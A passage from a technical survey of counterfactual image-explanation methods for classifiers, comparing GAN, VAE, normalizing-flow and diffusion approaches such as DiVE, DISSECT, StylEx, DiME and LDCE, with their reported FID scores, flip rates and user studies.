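On CelebA faces, Progressive Exaggeration produced more realistic images than xGEM, a method that searches a VAE's latent space by gradient descent. Realism was measured by the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the overall statistics of generated and real images and is lower when they are more alike. Progressive Exaggeration scored 35.8 for smiling and 53.4 for age, against 106.3 and 117.9 for xGEM. A face-recognition network matched 85.3% of Progressive Exaggeration's smile edits to the original person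 and 0% of xGEM's, which were blurry.

Singla and colleagues also retrained the age model with different weights on its loss terms. Without the reconstruction and cycle terms, face recognition fell from 72.2% to 0%, so those terms clearly preserve identity. The effects of the other terms are less clear. Dropping the KL term raised recognition to 99.4% and improved FID to 44.9, which suggests that matching the requested classifier output reduces image quality somewhat. But increasing that term's weight tenfold also raised recognition, to 96.8%, so the relationship between weights and scores is not simple.

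### Why it finds one path, and how to find several

Suppose a classifier labels a face "smiling" if it has either blond hair or a fringe. Adding either would raise the classifier's output, but the generator in Progressive Exaggeration receives only an image and a bin number, and it always produces the same picture from the same inputs. Any change that reaches the bin satisfies the loss, and training doesn't reward the generator for finding a second edit, so it may make only one edit or blend the two.

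The single path also tends to be obvious. Rodríguez, Caccia and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Trivial Counterfactual Explanations with Diverse Valuable Explanations*, call an explanation trivial if it changes the attribute that the classifier should detect. For example, adding a smile to raise a smile score reveals little about the classifier's weaknesses. Their method, DiVE, looks for several edits at once and steers them away from that attribute.

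DiVE first trains a VAE whose training encourages each number in the code to control a separate property of the image. It then freezes the VAE and searches for $n$ perturbations $\epsilon_1,\dots,\epsilon_n$ of one image's code by minimising

$$\sum_i \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CF}}(\epsilon_i) + \lambda\sum_i\bigl(\lVert x-\tilde{x}_i\rVert_1+\gamma\lVert\epsilon_i\rVert_1\bigr)+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{div}}.$$

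The first term is small when the edited image $\tilde{x}_i$ gets the desired output. The second penalises changes to the pixels and to the code, using absolute values so that each perturbation tends to alter only a few numbers. $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{div}}$ grows when two perturbations point in similar or opposite directions.

Perturbations in different directions can still all alter the smile, so DiVE also restricts which numbers in the latent code each perturbation may change. It measures the classifier's sensitivity to the code with the Fisher information matrix, the average of $\nabla_z \ln p(y|z)\,\nabla_z \ln p(y|z)^{T}$. Each diagonal entry measures how strongly one number affects the output. The most influential numbers probably encode the intended attribute. One version sorts the numbers by influence and gives each perturbation its own block. The strongest version uses the whole matrix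 to group numbers that act together on the output, then confines each perturbation to one group. Because the groups do not overlap, the diversity term is unnecessary.

To count non-trivial explanations, Rodríguez and colleagues used an oracle, a separate classifier trained on a much larger set of faces. An edit counts if it changes the target classifier's prediction but not the oracle's. For a classifier of youth, 51.07% of edits from the strongest version of DiVE counted, against 43.51% for plain DiVE and 5.12% for Progressive Exaggeration. An adversarial example would also change one classifier's prediction and not the other's, so the score alone doesn't establish that every counted edit is meaningful. Progressive Exaggeration changed fewer attributes per edit than DiVE, 3.74 against 4.58, although Rodríguez and colleagues say DiVE changed the fewest.

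DiVE's images also had better FID scores, 29.4 for smiling (compared with 35.8 for Progressive Exaggeration) and 33.8 for age. The advantage for smiling depended on training the VAE to match a pretrained network's features instead of raw pixels. With a pixel loss, the score was 55.9.

Both methods were tested on a classifier with a planted bias, trained on data where the smiling faces were male and the others female. The oracle detected a change of gender in 22% of the faces that DiVE edited towards "smiling", and in 12% of those edited by Progressive Exaggeration. Rodríguez and colleagues put the classifier's real bias at 75%, so both methods detected the bias but greatly understated it. Progressive Exaggeration's gender changes are also harder to attribute to the classifier, because its generator trains on the same biased data and could learn directly from it that smiling faces are male.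 DiVE's VAE had not trained on the biased set.

*DISSECT* (Ghandeharioun, Li and colleagues, 2021) keeps the structure of Progressive Exaggeration and gives the generator a second control. Besides the desired output, the generator receives the number of one of $K$ "knobs", each of which should reach that output through a different change to the image. To keep the knobs distinct, *DISSECT* trains another network, the concept disentangler, alongside the generator. This network takes an image before and after an edit and predicts which knob produced the change. The generator is penalized when the prediction is wrong, which discourages knobs that do the same thing. The method does not require concepts to be labeled in advance.

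The clearest test used computer-drawn scenes and a classifier that labels a scene positive if the object is red or the floor is cyan. Progressive Exaggeration found only one of these two features. When Ghandeharioun and colleagues gave it several controls for changing the image but no disentangler, all of the controls made the same change. DISSECT found both features. Ghandeharioun and colleagues also trained a smile classifier on CelebA images in which every smiling face had blond hair or a fringe and no other face had either. One DISSECT control mainly turned the hair blond, and the other added a fringe.

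They also trained a new network to identify which knob produced each edit from the before and after images. The table gives this network's recall, averaged over the knobs. Recall is the share of each knob's edits that the network identified correctly.

| Dataset | Progressive Exaggeration with several knobs | DISSECT |
|---|---|---|
| Computer-drawn scenes | 30.3% | 100% |
| Synthetic skin lesions | 0.7% | 74.6% |
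| CelebA faces | 15.2% | 96.1% |

A large gain on this score was expected, because the disentangler is trained for the same thing the score measures. The experiments with planted features are better evidence, because the right answers were known. For the synthetic lesions, DISSECT found jagged borders and uneven colour, which define melanoma in that dataset, and surgical pen marks, which are a shortcut. The extra control had no consistent effect on realism. FID improved from 13.3 to 11.1 on faces and worsened from 24.3 to 27.5 on lesions.

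Neither method guarantees a complete list. DiVE produces one edit per group of code numbers and may miss others within the group, and DISSECT can show at most $K$ routes. Ghandeharioun and colleagues add that some of these routes may not correspond to anything a person can name.

### Generators with an exact inverse

All of these edits start from an imperfect copy of the photograph. A normalizing flow, a generator made entirely of reversible layers, avoids this problem. Every image has exactly one code, and decoding that code returns the same image. Dombrowski and colleagues call edits made in a flow's latent space "diffeomorphic counterfactuals" because a smooth map with a smooth inverse is a diffeomorphism.

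Their analysis also explains why searching among codes works better than searching among pixels. A small gradient step in the code changes the image by approximately

$$\lambda\,J J^{T}\,\nabla_x f_t, \qquad J=\frac{\partial g}{\partial z},$$

whereas a search over pixels changes it by $\lambda\nabla_x f_t$. The matrix $J$ records how each pixel responds to each number in the code. Multiplying by $JJ^{T}$ enlarges changes that the generator makes easily and shrinks those it hardly ever makes. Dombrowski and colleagues prove that, for a well-trained flow, the component of the step that leads off the data manifold shrinks to zero as the data become more tightly concentrated around it.

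One experiment used points along a helix in three-dimensional space, where distance from the manifold could be measured directly. Over 1,000 successful searches, the median final distance was 2.34 when the search moved the points themselves and 0.01 when it moved their latent codes.

A similar theorem covers GANs and autoencoders, on the stronger assumption that they can generate all of the data, so the search can stay near realistic images without exact reconstruction. Exact reconstruction does ensure that the whole change in the classifier's output comes from the edit, but it doesn't ensure that the edit changes only one concept.

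Flows need a lot of memory because every layer must be as large as the image. They are also less expressive than GANs and VAEs, according to the survey *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation* (2023), because each layer must be reversible. For faces of 1024 by 1024 pixels, Dombrowski and colleagues switched to StyleGAN and an approximate inverse. With an earlier GAN, the copies did not reproduce one person's arm properly, and the backgrounds changed more than they did with the flow.

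*Plausible Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Latent Space with Normalizing Flows* (Lenkiewicz, Musiałek and colleagues, 2026) uses an ordinary autoencoder to encode and decode images, and a flow to estimate how probable a latent code is for the target class. The search then favours probable codes. On MNIST digits, this raised the log density, the flow's measure of plausibility, from about −134 for the best earlier method to −121. The CelebA results show that a higher log density doesn't guarantee more realistic images. The older method REVISE scored −1909, slightly better than the new method's −1951, but its images were far less realistic, with an FID of 443 against 124.

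### Practical choices

A pretrained generator can serve many classifiers, while a generator like Progressive Exaggeration's needs retraining for each. Alipour and colleagues point out that the pretrained generator may even have been trained on different data. Rodríguez and colleagues tested this with pictures of letters and found that DiVE still produced non-trivial edits for one set of letters when its VAE had been trained on another.

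Gradient search with a pretrained generator can stall. In *LeapFactual*, Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that 83% of its edits to handwritten digits reached the target digit, compared with 94% for a generator trained on the classifier's outputs. They attribute the lower rate to vanishing gradients. Part of the problem is that the slope of the target class's probability $p$ with respect to its logit is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 when $p$ is 0.5 but about 0.001 when $p$ is 0.001. Searching on the logit removes that factor, although the gradient can still shrink inside the classifier or the decoder.

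Their own method, which reached 99%, trains a small additional network on the codes of a pretrained generator. This network repeatedly removes a little of the information about the current class and adds a little about the target class. The method requires only labels from the classifier, not gradients.

Large steps can jump well past the decision boundary and change more of the image than necessary. Cao and colleagues recommend starting with many small steps. When there are more than two classes, recording every class's output is useful because the path from one class to another can pass through a third.

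Where the path stops also matters. An edit that barely crosses the boundary may not look like a real member of the target class. Cao and colleagues showed this by adding edited galaxy images, labelled with their target class, to a classifier's training set. Edits that stopped at the boundary lowered the classifier's accuracy from 81.1% to 79.7%, while edits that went further raised it to 82.4%. Edits that stop at the boundary are still useful for explaining a classifier, because they show what it accepts as a member of the class.

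The hardest problem arises when the encoder discards a detail that the classifier uses. For example, Singla and colleagues' generator preserved the size and shape of the lungs in chest X-rays but reproduced the collar bones poorly. If a classifier relied on such a detail, no path through the latent space would show it. The simplest check is to run the classifier on the reconstruction before editing it. If the output differs much from the output for the original image, the edited series starts from what is effectively a different image, so researchers should exclude it and report how many images they excluded for this reason. A matching output is reassuring but not conclusive, because two errors in the reconstruction can cancel out.

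Better copies help, and they can come from a flow, a stronger method of finding GAN codes, or a loss based on a network's features. The training can also take the classifier's response into account. The KL term in Progressive Exaggeration does this when the requested change is zero, by penalising a copy that the classifier scores differently from the original. StylEx applies the same idea to StyleGAN.

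## Finding the attributes a classifier relies on with StyleGAN

An investigator has to choose a concept before measuring its effect. Someone who tests a face classifier for eyeglasses and grey hair won't discover that it also responds to eyebrow thickness. One solution is to take a generator with thousands of separate controls, try each one, and keep those that change the classifier's output. *Explaining in Style* (Lang, Gandelsman and colleagues, 2021) introduced such a method, StylEx, which uses StyleGAN2, an improved version of StyleGAN.

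### The controls inside StyleGAN2

StyleGAN2 draws an image in layers, each of which works on a stack of grids called channels. The generator converts its 512-number code into one number per channel, which sets how strongly that channel contributes to the picture. In *StyleSpace Analysis*, Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman (2020) call the full list of these numbers StyleSpace. For 1024 by 1024 pixel images, it has 9,088 entries. Of these, 3,040 affect only colour, and the other 6,048 control the picture's features.

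A single number in StyleSpace often controls a single visible property. Wu and colleagues found separate numbers for whether the ear is visible, for its shape and for an earring. They also used 500,000 generated faces and a set of attribute classifiers to compare StyleSpace with StyleGAN2's other codes on two scores. Disentanglement is high when each number captures at most one attribute, and completeness is high when each attribute depends on at most one number. StyleSpace scored 0.75 for disentanglement and 0.87 for completeness, compared with 0.54 and 0.57 for the 512-number codes and 0.31 and 0.21 for the random starting codes.

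Some attributes are not controlled by any single channel. Wu and colleagues looked for single-channel controls for 26 attributes and found them for 16. The failures included "young", "chubby" and "high cheekbones". Jeanneret and colleagues' smile classifier mistook high cheekbones for a smile, so a search through single channels could miss a feature that a real classifier relies on.

To find the channel for a chosen attribute, Wu and colleagues collect 10 to 30 example images and look for the channels whose values differ most consistently from the average. This still requires knowing which attribute to look for. The generator may also leave out attributes the classifier relies on, because it is trained only to make realistic images. A retinal scan can look realistic without the small lesion that leads a classifier to report disease, and if the generator never produces the lesion, no channel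 controls it. When Lang and colleagues trained a StyleGAN2 on retinal scans without the classifier, its images all fell into the "healthy" class.

### Training the generator with the classifier

StylEx trains an encoder, a generator and a discriminator together, while the target classifier stays fixed. Each training image $x$ goes through four steps:

1. The classifier computes its output, $C(x)$.
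2. The encoder turns the image into a code, $E(x)$.
3. The program appends $C(x)$ to the code. The generator converts the combined list into StyleSpace numbers and draws a copy of the image, $x' = G(E(x), C(x))$.
4. The classifier computes its output for the copy, $C(x')$.

The training loss is a sum of four terms:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{adv}}+\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{reg}}+\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{rec}}+\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{cls}}.$$

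The adversarial term $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{adv}}$ penalises copies that the discriminator can tell from real images. The regularisation term $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{reg}}$ comes from StyleGAN2 and encourages steps of equal size in the code to change the picture by similar amounts. The reconstruction term keeps the copy close to the original in three ways:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{rec}}=\lVert x'-x\rVert_1+\mathrm{LPIPS}(x',x)+\lVert E(x')-E(x)\rVert_1.$$

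The first part adds up the pixel differences between the two images. LPIPS compares their internal features in a pretrained network, which tracks human judgements of similarity better than pixel differences do. The last part compares the encoder's codes for the two images.

The classifier term, $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{cls}}=D_{\mathrm{KL}}[C(x')\,\|\,C(x)]$, is the KL divergence between the classifier's outputs for the copy and the original. Progressive Exaggeration uses the same divergence. If the copy lacks a lesion, few pixels change, so the reconstruction term barely increases. But if the missing lesion switches the classifier's output from "diseased" to "healthy", the classifier term becomes large, and training pushes the generator to draw lesions.

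StylEx appends $C(x)$ to the code so that the classifier's output directly affects the StyleSpace numbers, each of which is a weighted sum of the entries in the combined list, plus a constant. Its generator learns only to copy images, unlike the one in Progressive Exaggeration, which learns to change an image to get a requested classifier output. StylEx makes its edits after training by changing individual StyleSpace numbers.

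### The AttFind search

Suppose the classifier labels faces "young" or "old", and the aim is to find what would make it choose "young". The search algorithm, AttFind, starts with a set of images that the classifier labels "old":

1. For every image and every StyleSpace coordinate, increase the coordinate, draw the new image and record the change in the logit for "young". Then do the same with the coordinate decreased.
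2. Average the changes over all the images, separately for each coordinate and direction. Discard any coordinate that raises the average in both directions, because its effect is inconsistent.
3. Keep the coordinate and direction with the largest average.
4. Remove every image whose logit rose by more than a set threshold under that edit.
5. Repeat with the images and coordinates that remain, until the list is long enough or no images are left.

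An invented example shows why the fourth step matters. Of 100 faces labelled "old", 50 wear eyeglasses. One coordinate removes the eyeglasses and raises the logit by 3 in those 50 faces, an average of 1.5 over the whole set. Another lightens the lenses and raises the logit by 2.4 in the same faces, an average of 1.2. A third darkens grey hair and raises the logit by 2 in 40 of the faces without eyeglasses, an average of 0.8. Ranking by average effect would put the two eyeglasses coordinates first. AttFind picks the first of them and, with a threshold of 1.5, removes the 50 faces it explains. Among the remaining faces, lightening the lenses has no effect and darkening the hair has an average effect of 1.6, so hair comes second.

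Lang and colleagues note that these averages can be seen as estimates of an average causal effect, which makes them similar to Goyal and colleagues' EncDec-CaCE. As written, AttFind subtracts the score of the original image instead of the score of the generator's copy, so each difference includes reconstruction error. For a given image, this error is the same for every coordinate, so it doesn't change the ranking, but it can affect which coordinates AttFind discards and which images pass the threshold.

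The four strongest attributes for the age classifier were skin tone, eyebrow thickness, eyeglasses and hair colour. Those for a classifier of cats and dogs included an open or closed mouth, eye shape, and pointed or dropped ears.

The same coordinates can explain a single image, and Lang and colleagues describe two ways to choose them. **Independent selection** tests each coordinate on that image separately and shows the few with the largest effects, which can differ from the strongest attributes across the dataset. **Subset selection** looks for edits that together flip the decision. It applies the strongest edit, then keeps adding whichever edit has the largest further effect until the label flips. In one example, three edits to a diseased leaf each changed the classifier's output only slightly, but together they flipped the label to "healthy". Because the search adds one edit at a time,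 it can miss a pair of edits that work only in combination.

### How much the classifier-specific training adds

Lang and colleagues changed up to ten attributes in each of 1,000 randomly chosen images and measured how often the classifier's decision flipped. They compared StylEx with two alternatives that use an ordinary StyleGAN2. One picks the channels whose values differ most between the two classes, following Wu and colleagues, and the other uses AttFind.

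| Classifier | Ordinary StyleGAN2, channels that differ between classes | Ordinary StyleGAN2, AttFind | StylEx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retinal disease | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100% |
| Species of wild cat | 11.8% | 18.9% | 66.7% |
| Healthy or sick leaves | 14.6% | 58.2% | 91.2% |
| Cats or dogs | 1.0% | 15.7% | 25.0% |
| Age of a face | 16.9% | 93.0% | 93.9% |
| Gender of a face | 14.3% | 82.7% | 83.2% |

For faces, nearly all of the improvement comes from AttFind's search, and training the generator with the classifier adds less than one percentage point. A channel can differ between young and old faces without affecting the classifier, for the same reason that subtracting average scores was misleading in the bicycle example. AttFind avoids selecting such channels by testing each channel's effect on the classifier.

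For leaves and retinas, where the classes differ in small details, the training raises the flip rate from 58.2% to 91.2% and from 0% to 100%, respectively. The experiment removed the classifier term and the appended output together, so it doesn't show how much each contributes.

Cats and dogs differ in so many ways that changing ten attributes flipped the classifier's decision on only a quarter of the images. Changing 40 attributes flipped 94%, but an explanation with 40 parts is hard to take in. Changing more attributes may also reduce image quality. A replication study titled *[Re] Explaining in Style* retrained StylEx at low resolution on three datasets and found that FID got worse as the number of changed attributes increased.

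A high flip rate doesn't rule out adversarial examples either, because the generator trains on feedback from the classifier.

### Whether people can recognise the attributes

Lang and colleagues also tested whether people could recognise the changes. Participants saw two animations of the same attribute changing in different images, then picked which of two further animations showed that attribute. Guessing would give a score of 0.5. For cats and dogs, participants scored 0.933 with StylEx's top six attributes and 0.65 with the channels chosen by class difference. The corresponding scores were 0.96 and 0.783 for perceived gender, 0.983 and 0.85 for perceived age, and 0.916 and 0.91 for leaves.

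Other participants described each change in one to four words. For all but one of StylEx's attributes, the descriptions all had a word in common, such as "glasses".

van de Geijn, Kyriacou and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Explaining in Style*, repeated both parts with 30 people in each. They obtained 0.94 for gender and 0.978 for age on the matching task. The descriptions agreed less than in the original study. The most common word appeared in 90% of the descriptions for the eyebrow and eyeglasses attributes, but in only 37% for one that lightens the skin and 30% for one that affects the teeth.

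The matching task tests whether an attribute looks the same from one image to the next and different from the other attributes. Participants could do it well without knowing that a classifier was involved. In the leaf results, for example, people recognised the channels chosen by class difference 91% of the time, yet changing ten of them flipped the classifier's decision on only 14.6% of the images. Testing whether counterfactual images help people predict or judge a classifier needs different experiments.

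### The cost of training and the need for names

Like Progressive Exaggeration, StylEx needs a new generator for each classifier. Lang and colleagues told van de Geijn and colleagues, who attempted a replication, that training one took about a week on eight GPUs. Lang's team couldn't release the training code because it depended on internal software, so the replication team rebuilt it. Using the weights of the published age model, they recovered the same top attributes, which supports AttFind. Training from scratch went less well, even on handwritten digits of 32 by 32 pixels. Some runs stalled, and the example they show of a successful run used a classifier that labelled every digit "8", so the generator had in effect trained without a classifier. Their study therefore doesn't provide an independent check of the benefit of classifier-specific training.

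AttFind outputs a list of coordinates, and a person has to look at the pictures and decide what each coordinate changes. This is easy when the change is a pair of eyeglasses, but naming a change in a retinal scan takes expertise, so researchers who applied StylEx to medical images used panels of experts.

### Looking for directions in diffusion models

An ordinary diffusion model has no short code to search. A diffusion autoencoder adds an encoder that summarises the image in a short code, typically 512 numbers, which the diffusion model uses as it removes noise. A second code, as large as the image, stores fine details such as the arrangement of individual hairs. The model can closely reproduce a photograph from the two codes, and changing the short code edits the photograph's content.

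In *DiffEx*, Bourou, Mahanta and colleagues (2025) adapt StylEx to this kind of generator. They append the classifier's output to the short code and include the same classifier term in the loss. They train small networks that each propose a direction, instead of testing single coordinates. Training rewards each network for edits that have similar effects on different images and differ from the other networks' edits. A ranking step like AttFind's then keeps the directions that most affect the classifier.

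On microscope images of breast cancer cells, DiffEx found several changes that separate untreated cells from cells treated with a toxic drug. One direction removed the cytoplasm and all but one nucleus, and another removed most of the cytoplasm but left more nuclei. On a second cell dataset, every direction showed the same change, the scattering of the Golgi apparatus. Bourou and colleagues suggest that these images, which had only two colour channels, may not have contained enough variety.

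*Global Counterfactual Directions* avoids training a generator for each classifier and needs only the classifier's outputs, not its gradients. Sobieski and Biecek (2024) start from a single image. They make many small random changes to its short code, decode each one, and record the classifier's score and the LPIPS distance from the original. A small network then learns to predict both numbers from the code $z$. Its gradient gives a direction,

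$$d_g=\nabla_z\bigl(p^{f}(z)+\lambda\,p^{s}(z)\bigr),$$

where $p^f$ is the predicted score, $p^s$ the predicted distance and $\lambda$ the weight on staying close. Moving against $d_g$ lowers the score. The program then applies this direction to other images and tries several step sizes on each.

A direction found from one face flipped 96.0% of an age classifier's decisions and 97.5% of a smile classifier's on CelebA-HQ. On chest X-rays, the flip rate ranged from 74.7% for lung lesions to 91.4% for lung opacity. But a direction that works across images may not correspond to a single attribute. The age direction changed the skin and mouth of one woman and the upper lip of two men. Directions found from five different faces had almost the same flip rate but changed the pictures in visibly different ways. Sobieski and Biecek can find more directions by looking for those along which the same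 small network's predictions curve most, but these often have lower flip rates.

Bourou and colleagues compared the two methods. On a gender classifier, DiffEx mainly shortened the hair, while the global method changed several attributes at once and moved the classifier's output further. On the cell images, the global method found no usable explanation, which they attribute to its reliance on a single starting image. The lack of classifier-specific training may also have contributed, as it did for StyleGAN2 on retinas.

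Two other methods use diffusion autoencoders. *DifCluE* (2025) clusters the codes within each class to find several directions per class. Bender and Morik (2026), in *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders*, replace the encoder with a pretrained model such as CLIP, which links images to text, and split its codes into separate components. On a dataset of simple squares, their method made about 64 images per second, while SCE, which searches by gradient, made about 0.02. However, 17.5% of their method's edits flipped the predictions of both the classifier and a second classifier trained to imitate it, compared with 36.0% for SCE.

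### Starting from names instead

Starting the search with words avoids the naming problem. *Explaining in Diffusion* (Kazimi, Allada and Yanardag, 2024) presents a different method also called DiffEx. A vision-language model lists attributes for a subject, from broad ones such as "beard" to specific types of beard. A text-guided image editor adds each attribute to sample images, and the program keeps the attributes that most change the classifier's score. In one test, adding a collar made a classifier more likely to label an animal a dog. The method needs no new generator for each classifier, but it can find only listed attributes, and Kazimi and colleagues acknowledge that some edits change other attributes too.

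They also report that 35 people identified the edited attribute in bird pictures 88.4% of the time with their method and 76.5% of the time with StylEx. The comparison is unfair because the attribute's name appeared beside the pictures from their method but not beside those from StylEx.

The AI agent in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* proposes attributes itself, without needing a fixed list, and revises a proposal if the classifier's scores don't fit. In one experiment, the researchers built ten detectors that each depended on two attributes. The agent found both attributes in 80% of the detectors that required the two together, but in only 20% of those that responded to either one. According to the paper, this is probably because the agent stops once it has found one attribute that works. AttFind guards against this by removing the images that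 the first attribute explains and continuing the search on the rest.

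## Editing images with diffusion models

DiffEx and Global Counterfactual Directions both edit the short code of a diffusion autoencoder. Most other diffusion methods edit the image itself. They start from a partly noised image, and at each denoising step the target classifier's gradient pushes it a little further towards the desired class. The classifier was trained on clean images, so its output and gradient are unreliable while the image is noisy, which is most of the process.

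### Guiding the noise removal

Bayes' rule splits the direction towards probable images of class $y$ into two parts:

$$\nabla_{x_t}\log p(x_t\mid y)=\nabla_{x_t}\log p(x_t)+\nabla_{x_t}\log p(y\mid x_t).$$

The first part points towards images that look real. The diffusion network already supplies it, because its prediction of the noise, $\epsilon_\theta(x_t)$, is this direction multiplied by $-\sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}$. The second part is the classifier's gradient. Multiplying it by the same factor and adding a weight $\eta$ gives the guidance formula, which Schrodi, Farid and colleagues, in *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations*, write as

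$$\hat{\epsilon}(x_t)=\epsilon_\theta(x_t)-\eta\,\sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}\;\nabla_{x_t}\log p(y\mid x_t).$$

A larger $\eta$ pushes the image harder towards the class. The formula needs a classifier that works on the noisy image $x_t$. For ordinary image generation, developers can train a separate classifier on noisy images, but a counterfactual made this way would explain that classifier instead of the one under study. Methods for counterfactual images therefore try to obtain a clean image at each step to give the target classifier.

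### Denoising fully at every step

Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie's *Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (2022) introduced the first such method, DiME. Weng, Pegios and colleagues (2023), in *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation*, summarise it as a loop:

1. Add noise to the photograph, up to an intermediate level.
2. From the current noisy picture, run all the remaining denoising steps without guidance. This gives a clean picture.
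3. Compute a loss on the clean picture. One term is small when the classifier chooses the target class, and two others penalise distance from the original, in pixels and in the features of a pretrained network.
4. Use the gradient of this loss to take one guided step on the noisy picture, then go back to step 2.

DiME's loss depends on the clean image, but DiME has to change the noisy image $x_t$. It divides the gradient with respect to the clean image by $\sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}$ to get the gradient with respect to $x_t$. This works because, in the noising formula with the noise held fixed, a small change in $x_t$ changes the clean image by $1/\sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}$ times as much.

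DiME is slow because it uses each clean image for only one gradient and then discards it. According to *MaskDiME* (Guo, Christensen and colleagues, 2026), DiME starts 60 steps from the end of a 200-step schedule. One edit therefore takes 60 + 59 + … + 1 = 1,830 denoising steps, and if the label does not flip, DiME may repeat the whole run with a larger weight on the class. Weng and colleagues timed it at 12 hours and 10 minutes for 1,000 faces of 128 by 128 pixels. It needed only about 1.6 GB of memory.

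### A second classifier, or a filtered attack

*Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (DVCE; Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues, 2022) improves the gradient with a second classifier. Training this classifier on adversarial examples makes its gradients follow the visible features of objects more closely. DVCE combines the two gradients with a projection that limits the angle between them. The second classifier must be trained on the same data as the first, or similar data, so the method can't be used when those data are unavailable.

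A worse problem is that a viewer may not be able to tell from DVCE's images which features matter to the target classifier. Schrodi and colleagues ran DVCE with the target classifier removed, leaving only the robust one. In the examples they show, such as a tench turned into an eel, the result looks very similar to the full method's. They did not measure the similarity over many images, so it may not hold generally.

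Jeanneret and colleagues used a method called ACE to discover that a smile classifier responds to red cheeks. ACE starts with an adversarial attack. At each update, it adds noise to the picture, denoises it, passes the result to the classifier, and traces the gradient back to the picture. Faint patterns that fool a classifier tend to disappear in the noise, so the attack has to make visible changes. A second stage compares the result with the original photograph, restores the regions that barely changed, and uses the diffusion model to blend the two images.

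ACE took about 2 hours and 18 minutes for the same 1,000 faces but used 13.1 GB of memory, eight times as much as DiME. Weng and colleagues point out that ACE's second stage doesn't use the classifier, so the label can flip back at that stage. They also note that ACE only needs to cross the decision boundary, whereas DiME and its successors push the target probability as high as they can. This may explain why Schrodi and colleagues found that ACE left ImageNet photographs almost unchanged, which made the important features hard to identify.

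### Estimating the clean image in one step

Weng and colleagues' FastDiME keeps DiME's outer loop and removes the inner one. The noising formula gives $x_t$ from a clean image and some noise. Solving it for the clean image, with the network's prediction in place of the true noise, gives

$$\bar{x}_0=\frac{x_t-\sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t)}{\sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}}.$$

FastDiME's estimate of the clean image is the average of all the clean images that could lie behind the noisy one, so it is blurry while there is still a lot of noise. But it gives a steadier gradient than DiME's clean image, which is one random draw from those possibilities, so the gradient varies between draws. On a toy problem with points in a plane, FastDiME reached the target class faster than DiME, averaged over 100 runs.

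FastDiME also restricts the edit to certain regions. Halfway through denoising, it starts comparing its estimate of the final image with the original photograph and marks the pixels that differ most. It replaces all the other pixels with those of the original, adding enough noise to match the current step.

Editing the 1,000 faces took 46 minutes, about 16 times faster than DiME, and used the same amount of memory. The paper's figure of 20 times is for a version that doesn't use the mask and took 36 minutes. On the smile edits, FID was somewhat worse, at 4.18 compared with 3.17 for DiME, but a face-recognition network matched 99.8% of the edited faces to the original person, compared with 98.3% for DiME. A version that runs twice, reusing the mask from the first run, closed most of the gap in FID and took 90 minutes.

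### Editing a compressed image

All of these methods need a diffusion model trained on the same kind of images as the classifier. Schrodi and colleagues developed LDCE to avoid this requirement. It uses a *latent* diffusion model, in which an autoencoder compresses the image to a smaller grid of codes and the diffusion model adds and removes noise there. One version uses Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained on a very broad collection of captioned pictures, with a text prompt that names the target class. Another uses a model trained on ImageNet with class labels. At each step, LDCE estimates the clean code, decodes it into an image for the classifier, and passes the gradient back through the decoder.

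Following the classifier's gradient alone gave blurry, unrealistic pictures, so Schrodi and colleagues added a filter. Their diffusion models can predict the noise with or without the class name, and the difference between the two predictions is the direction in which the diffusion model would change the image to draw the class. The filter measures the angle between this direction and the classifier's gradient at each position in the latent code, and sets the gradient to zero where the angle is too large.

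| LDCE on 10,000 ImageNet photographs | FID without filter | FID with filter | Flip rate without filter | Flip rate with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion model trained on ImageNet | 21.7 | 14.0 | 98.4% | 83.1% |
| Stable Diffusion with text | 38.0 | 21.0 | 98.5% | 84.4% |

The filter makes the pictures look better but loses about one flip in seven. Some of the lost flips were probably adversarial noise. Others may have depended on features that the classifier uses but the generator doesn't associate with the class, such as shortcuts. Schrodi and colleagues acknowledge that the filter can suppress the classifier's signal, but note that, unlike DVCE's second classifier, it cannot add features of its own.

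They also checked whether the edits had identified real weaknesses. A classifier had labelled a young bald eagle "kite", and the edit that corrected the label gave the bird a white head and tail, which only adults have. Similar edits suggested that the classifier confused painted wooden spoons with maracas and closed sandals with running shoes. They collected new photographs of such cases from the internet, and the classifier mislabelled 88% of the eagles, 74% of the spoons and 48% of the sandals. Few other papers on these methods test an explanation on new photographs.

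### Restricting the edit to one region

FastDiME and ACE derive their masks from changes already made to the image. In *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint*, Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and colleagues (2025) argue for choosing the region before editing. Their example is a jay that an earlier method edited until the classifier chose "bulbul". The edit altered the bird's head, its feathers, the texture of the branch and the copyright caption, so it was unclear which changes mattered. If the label still flips when the method can alter only the head, then changing the head is enough to flip it.

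Their method, RCSB, treats the edit as filling a hole in the picture. It uses a relative of diffusion that starts from the photograph with the region masked out, instead of from a picture that is noisy all over. The classifier can then use the intact surroundings, but the filling is still noisy at first. Sobieski and colleagues fixed this in stages and measured FID after each one, on about 2,000 edits between zebras and sorrels, which are reddish-brown horses:

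- With the classifier applied directly to the noisy filling, FID was 46.4.
- A one-step estimate of the clean image brought it down to 27.5.
- Smoothing the gradient from step to step lowered it to 23.1, and rescaling it by its initial size to 20.2.
- Starting from a partly noised copy of the original region, instead of from nothing, lowered it to 16.1.

A user can draw the editable region by hand. Otherwise the program computes a heatmap, adds up its values within small square cells, and selects the cells with the highest totals until they cover a set share of the image, 10 to 30% in the main experiments. The program then cannot edit features that the heatmap misses. Even when an edit within the region flips the classifier's prediction, it doesn't show whether the colour, shape or texture was responsible.

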